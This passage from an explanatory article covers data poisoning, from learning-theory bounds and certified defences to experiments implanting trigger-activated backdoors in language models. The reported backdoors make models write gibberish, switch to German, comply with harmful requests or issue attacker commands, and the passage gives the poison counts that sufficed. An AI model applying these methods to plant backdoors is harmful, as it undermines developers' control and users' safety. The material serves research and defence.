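and the excess is at least half the difference between G(p + 0.01) and G(p − 0.01). When we add up the seven differences, everything cancels except Δ = G(0.57) − G(0.43). The average excess over the seven biases is therefore at least Δ/14.

The learner could make Δ small by giving nearly the same answer at 0.43 as at 0.57. But then it does badly on those two coins without any attack, with an average excess of 0.07(1 − Δ). The mean of these two averages is

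½ · (0.07 + 0.0014Δ),

or about 3.5 percentage points whatever Δ is. Every learner therefore has an excess of at least about 3.5 points on one of the nine coins, while the random threshold never exceeds 7.1. (The adversary's budget has to be slightly above 1 per cent, because the number of changes that shift the bias by 0.01 varies. With a million tosses, 10,300 changes are nearly always enough.)

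The same nine coins give the lower bound for every sample size n. Most lower bounds in learning theory choose a new hard distribution for each sample size, which leaves open whether a learner might do much better on every fixed distribution once it has enough data. Learners often do when the adversary is untargeted or absent. Chornomaz and colleagues ruled this out here with a pigeonhole argument. At each sample size, some coin on the list is bad for the learner, and since the list is finite, one coin must be bad at infinitely many sample sizes. That coin can depend on the learner. For the majority rule it is the fair coin, while at p = 0.6 the same rule eventually has no excess error.

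### From one coin to a class of classifiers

In 2025 Chornomaz and colleagues showed that, for every class H of VC dimension d, the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, when the number of examples n is at least 1/η. With fewer examples, the adversary can't replace even one.

Without an adversary, the excess is of order √(d/n). Comparing the two expressions shows that, in the worst case, corrupting a fraction η of the data does as much harm as cutting the training set to about 1/η clean examples. For example, an adversary who controls 0.1 per cent of a million records can do roughly as much harm as cutting the set to a thousand clean ones. The realizable rates d/n and dη are related in the same way.

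For the lower bound, suppose that H shatters d points, and treat them as equally common coins, each with its own bias. As with the separate hospitals, the adversary can corrupt a fraction dη of the test coin's tosses, which turns √η into √(dη). To prevent the learner from inferring one coin's bias from the others, the proof draws each bias independently from a list like the one above. For ten coins and η = 0.1 per cent, the lower bound is again about 3.5 points, and a separate random threshold for each coin keeps the excess to about 7.1 points.

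The upper bound is harder to prove because a general class has no single count that the learner can compare with a threshold. One possible approach is Gao and colleagues' defence, which trains on a small random sample. A sample of s examples contains a poisoned one with probability at most sη, and the ordinary excess error is of order √(d/s). The best s makes these equal and gives an excess error of order (dη)^(1/3). For dη = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1 per cent, up to constants, whereas √(dη) is 0.1 per cent. A larger sample would be more likely to contain poisoned examples, and a general learner, unlike a majority vote, may change its answer because of a single one.

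The 2025 algorithm uses a small sample only to shorten the list of candidates, and chooses among them with the rest of the data:

1. From the first half of the training set, draw a random sample of about √(d/(4η)) examples.
2. For each way in which H can label the points in the sample, keep one classifier from H that labels them that way.
3. Measure the error of each remaining classifier on the second half of the training set. Choose one at random, with probability proportional to e^(−β × error).

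The sample in step 1 has to be small enough to avoid poisoned examples but large enough for every classifier in H to have a close substitute among those kept. About √(d/η) examples are enough, up to a logarithm, because the learner only needs classifiers that agree on the sample to agree nearly everywhere. The chance that any of these examples is poisoned is at most √(dη). With the usual argument, the learner would need about 1/η examples to bring the loss from substitution down to √(dη), and a sample of that size would probably contain a poisoned example.

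Step 3 has the same trade-off as the random threshold, with 1/β in place of the width w. If N classifiers remain, choosing among them at random adds at most (ln N)/β to the average error on the second half. The adversary can change each measured error by at most 2η, even if it uses its whole budget on that half, so no classifier's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(4βη). Poisoning therefore adds error of order βη. Setting β = √(ln N/η) makes both terms of order √(η ln N), and ln N is at most about d times a logarithm.

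This selection method comes from differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. A private algorithm must produce nearly the same distribution of outputs when one person's record changes, so that the output reveals little about that person. A learner under attack needs a similar guarantee when ηn records change at once.

The algorithm establishes the rate but is not practical. For d = 10 and η = 10⁻⁶, the sample has 1,581 examples, and the general bound on the number of remaining classifiers is about 2 × 10²⁶. Chornomaz and colleagues study only what the data makes possible, not computing time. Their constants are also loose. The upper bound on the excess error, 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), is about 20 for one coin and η = 0.01, although an error can't exceed 1. The bound is below 1 only if dη is less than about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Their lower bound is √(dη)/36, so the two differ by a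 factor of about 1,300 even without the logarithm.

When the labels are almost clean, the deterministic vote may still be the better choice. If dη is 10⁻⁴ and the best classifier errs on 0.1 per cent of patients, then, ignoring constants, the vote has a total error of 0.1 per cent, while the randomized learner can add 1 per cent to the optimal error. The randomized learner has the advantage when the optimal error is larger than √(dη).

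### When the adversary sees the random numbers

So far the adversary has not known the learner's random choices, a setting called private randomness. With public randomness, the adversary sees those choices before it alters the data. It can then defeat the majority vote over 101 random tosses by changing the tosses in the sample.

The learner does no worse if the adversary knows the random threshold θ. Whatever θ is, the adversary's best attack is to turn as many ones into zeros as its budget allows if the test toss is 1, and as many zeros into ones if it is 0. Knowing θ lets the adversary predict whether this attack will work, but not find a better one.

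Chornomaz and colleagues use this to convert any learner with private randomness into one that is equally safe with public randomness. For a given training set and test point, let A be the probability that the original learner predicts 1. The new learner draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 if r is at most A. Whatever r is, an adversary who wants a 0 should make A as small as possible, and one who wants a 1 should make it as large as possible. For the vote over 101 tosses, A is a binomial probability that the new learner can calculate from the fraction of ones in the whole training set. If the original learner is more complicated, the new one may have to estimate A by running the original many times.

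This conversion makes the learner's output less interpretable. With private randomness, the algorithm for general classes can output the classifier it chose from H. The converted learner instead compares r with a separate probability for each test point, so the resulting classifier may lie outside H.

The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the adversary has to choose the coin before the learner draws r. Once the adversary knows r, the learner is a deterministic rule, and every deterministic rule fails badly on some coin, but by then the adversary can no longer change the coin. For a fair coin, η = 0.01 and an interval of width 0.28, θ falls within 0.01 of ½ about 7 per cent of the time. In those cases the adversary almost always wins, and the error rises from one half to nearly 1. In the rest, the adversary cannot reach the threshold, so the average excess error is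 about 3.6 percentage points. If the adversary could choose the coin after seeing θ, it would set p = θ and succeed nearly every time.

The guarantee is an average over test points drawn at random, so it doesn't cover an adversary who first reads the published θ and then searches many kinds of patient for one whose recovery rate happens to be close to θ.

### Untargeted noise, regression and more than two labels

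Randomness helps much less when the adversary doesn't know the test point. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that randomized predictions reduce the lowest achievable error under malicious noise from η/(1 − η) to half that value. Under nasty noise, they reduce it from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the learner is designed for a known distribution of examples. With η = 1 per cent, the error under nasty noise falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent when the distribution is unknown. In the coin problem, where the attack is targeted, randomness reduces the excess from 50 points to about 7.

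A square root of η also appears in regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a label, even without a targeted attack. According to *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026), if the noise has variance up to σ², an adversary can force a squared error of order ησ², unless the possible functions differ by less than that. The typical error is then of order σ√η, which is σ/10 for η = 1 per cent. As in the lower bounds for classification, the adversary makes data from two different functions look identical, here by replacing the observed values.

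With more than two labels, the VC dimension no longer determines how much data a learner needs, even without an adversary. The Natarajan dimension counts the points at which a class can choose freely between two labels, but some classes with Natarajan dimension 1 are not learnable, a known result restated in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025). Learnability depends instead on the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension. Dewasurendra (2026), in *Two Dimensions Govern Agnostic Multiclass Transduction*, finds that with noisy labels the error depends on both dimensions. Without poisoning, the best excess error is DS/n + √(N/n) up to logarithmic factors, where DS and N are the DS and Natarajan dimensions. If poisoning effectively reduced the data to 1/η examples, as in the two-label case, replacing 1/n by η would give the rate under targeted attack, but this extrapolation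 has not been proved.

All these rates describe the worst distribution for a class, but someone who has already trained a model wants to know how robust a particular prediction is to poisoning. For linear classifiers, *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on that robustness when the attacker can change only labels and doesn't know how the learner works.

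## Experiments on trained models, 2021 to 2026

One common learner, the K-nearest-neighbour classifier, finds the K training examples most similar to a test point and predicts their most common label. This makes it easy to calculate exactly how many replacements would change a prediction. Suppose K is 201, and the neighbours of a handwritten digit include 180 labelled "7" and 15 labelled "1", with the rest labelled as other digits. Each "7" that the adversary turns into a "1" shortens the lead of 165 by two, so the adversary needs at least 83 replacements to put "1" ahead. Gao and colleagues used this calculation in 2021 to measure robustness on MNIST, with all 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

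### Nearest neighbours and neural networks

The number of replacements needed grew almost linearly with K, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly. With a large K, the classifier labelled about 80 per cent of test images correctly even when the adversary could replace 100 training images, chosen separately for each test image. To withstand 100 replacements, a vote needs a lead of more than 200, so K must be above 200. Deleting examples was a much weaker attack than replacing or adding them, because the next nearest example takes the deleted neighbour's place and usually has the same label.

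An adversary attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 201 never needs more than 101 replacements, whatever the test image. The universal attack of 2018 has a budget of 744 replacements for 60,000 examples when μ and γ are both 1 per cent. It also requires honest training to fail occasionally, a condition the nearest-neighbour attack doesn't need.

No such formula exists for most other learners, so Gao and colleagues tried a simple attack that adds wrongly labelled examples, up to a fixed number. They used it on logistic regression, a two-layer multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network), and two convolutional networks, which are designed for images. One convolutional network had two layers, and the other was the larger AlexNet.

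The three neural networks had low error without poisoning but lost accuracy more easily under attack. Nearest neighbours with a large K was somewhat less accurate on clean data but lost less accuracy under attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that a flexible model fits its training data closely, including the adversary's examples. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a penalty on large weights. Both are standard ways to prevent a network from fitting its data too closely. They improved accuracy on clean data but reduced it under attack.

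These results come from one data set and one heuristic attack. A better attack could only lower the networks' accuracy further, though it might change their ranking. As with the vote on blood pressure thresholds, a low error rate in honest training doesn't mean that errors are hard to cause.

### Certified accuracy

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. Certified accuracy at budget k is the share of test points that receive the correct label and a guarantee that no k changes to the training data would alter it. In 2020, Levine and Feizi's partition-and-vote method reached a certified accuracy of about 50 per cent on MNIST at a budget of 448, which is 0.75 per cent of the number of training images. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because later methods make better use of each block of training data.

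The original certificate assumes that one poisoned example can flip a whole block's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many label flips each block's classifier can withstand. If the vote is 45 to 15 and changing any one classifier's vote takes three flips, the certificate rises from 14 flips to 44. The calculation runs in polynomial time for sufficiently wide neural networks, but it covers only adversaries who change labels. In the experiments, a few blocks with robust classifiers gave stronger guarantees than a very large number of small blocks, so the 2020 approach of using more and more blocks is not always best.

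Some of the highest certified accuracies come from tasks with very little training data. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts a large pretrained model to new classes using a few examples. On CIFAR-FS, a collection of small photographs, its method has a certified accuracy of 96 per cent against three poisoned examples, compared with about 60 per cent for partition and vote and about 48 per cent for nearest neighbours. These budgets are far too small to compare with those for MNIST, although three examples can be a large fraction of the data in such a task.

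The same work certifies accuracy when the adversary must use a single poisoned training set against all test points. At a budget of four, this raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS from about 90 to 94 per cent. The gain is small, so letting the adversary choose a new attack for each image is not the main reason the 90 per cent figure is pessimistic in this task.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

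Language models learn from public web text, which almost anyone can add to. Earlier poisoning experiments assumed that the adversary controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that would be about 150,000 documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison a model regardless of how much data it was trained on. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They aimed to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears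 only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Here, the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger means the text is visibly damaged, and 250 documents produced increases of more than 200. According to Anthropic, the increase at the end of training with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 documents, it was between 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

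In these runs the larger models also had more clean data, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could hide an effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned documents still determined success. The strongest evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoor there made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

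In another experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The share of poisoned data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. But the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of steps containing poison matters too. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, and the study doesn't show that a backdoor can survive the realistic training of an assistant.

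### Replications and disagreements

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for poisoning that makes an AI agent take a hidden action, based on 161 fine-tuning runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. But the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one on Llama. By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number, in a different kind of fine-tuning attack on data sets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples.

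More clean data can even help the adversary. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user's name was Michael. On their own, the examples had no effect. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 59 per cent when 30 per cent of the data was poisoned, and was zero when all the data was poisoned. Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provide the contrast that lets the model connect the behaviour with the name. They found the same pattern on MNIST, where adding 9,000 correctly labelled images raised an attack's success rate from 10 to 60 per cent. The effect still requires a minimum number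 of poisoned examples.

In a test with a harder goal, 250 poisoned documents were not enough. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice, using a backdoor that had to survive clean training after the poisoned stage. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, the success rate was zero. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. When 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the rate reached 93 per cent for one kind of trigger and 10 per cent for another.

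Neither the count nor the share explains all of Hu and colleagues' results. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, the success rate in one run per model was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 21 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Chance may account for much of this variation, since three runs of the largest model with the same trigger at the highest dose ranged from 4 to 20 per cent.

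### Why a constant count does not contradict the √n theorem

The universal theorem gives a number of replacements sufficient against every deterministic learner. A majority vote on an evenly split question needs on the order of that many, but 101 replacements are enough to defeat a nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 201, whether it has 60,000 training examples or 60 billion.

The table shows the universal budget for an outcome with μ = 0.01 and γ = 0.01. It counts the training data in units of 1,680 tokens, the average length of a poisoned document in the 2025 study. (For language models, the theorem applies to each random seed separately.)

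| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Universal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 8,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 14,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 27,700 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 37,800 |

The budget grows almost fivefold from the first row to the last, but 250 poisoned documents were enough in all four. A likely reason is that honest documents don't contain the trigger. In a majority vote, more data means more honest votes for the adversary to overcome, but more ordinary web text doesn't add examples of how to continue after the trigger. The lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues uses a similar weakness, since it relies on kinds of patient so rare that the adversary can control every example of them. A trigger lets the adversary create a new kind of input instead of relying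 on a rare one. Clean text can still teach a model indirectly to ignore strange phrases, but in these experiments more of it didn't noticeably raise the number of poisoned documents required.

But no one could have predicted the attack's success from the theorem. A model trained on honest text almost never writes gibberish in response to one particular phrase, so μ is close to zero and may be exactly zero. If it is exactly zero, the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiments also don't test the universal attack, which would require retraining models of this size an impossible number of times.

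The measured counts are also only upper bounds on the number of documents an adversary needs. The attack with 100 documents failed, but a better choice of 100 might succeed, and only a certificate can rule that out.

### Different games

The adversary usually replaces examples in the theorems but mostly inserts them in the language-model studies. An adversary who can only insert needs about twice as many changes to overturn a majority vote, because a replacement also removes an honest vote. The distinction hardly matters for a backdoor, since the training data has no honest examples of the trigger to remove.

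A larger difference is that a backdoor attacker also has to get the trigger into the input, whereas an instance-targeted attacker leaves the test point unaltered. But the backdoored model can behave normally on every input without the trigger, so testing its accuracy on such inputs doesn't reveal the attack. Adversarial risk doesn't measure the attack either, because it counts only errors on unaltered test points.

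A vote certificate applies to an input that contains a trigger, but the trigger might cause even a model trained on clean data to misclassify the input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops certificates that cover changes to the training data and the test input together. They rely on random sampling and added noise, and the experiments use MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

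The universal attack uses only correctly labelled examples, but most of these experiments drop that restriction. Gao and colleagues allowed wrong labels to make their attacks stronger. An auditor who opened one of the gibberish documents would immediately see that something was wrong. But Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 poisoned examples were lists of numbers that contained no German, and an auditor who read them one by one would have found nothing to connect them with the behaviour they produced.
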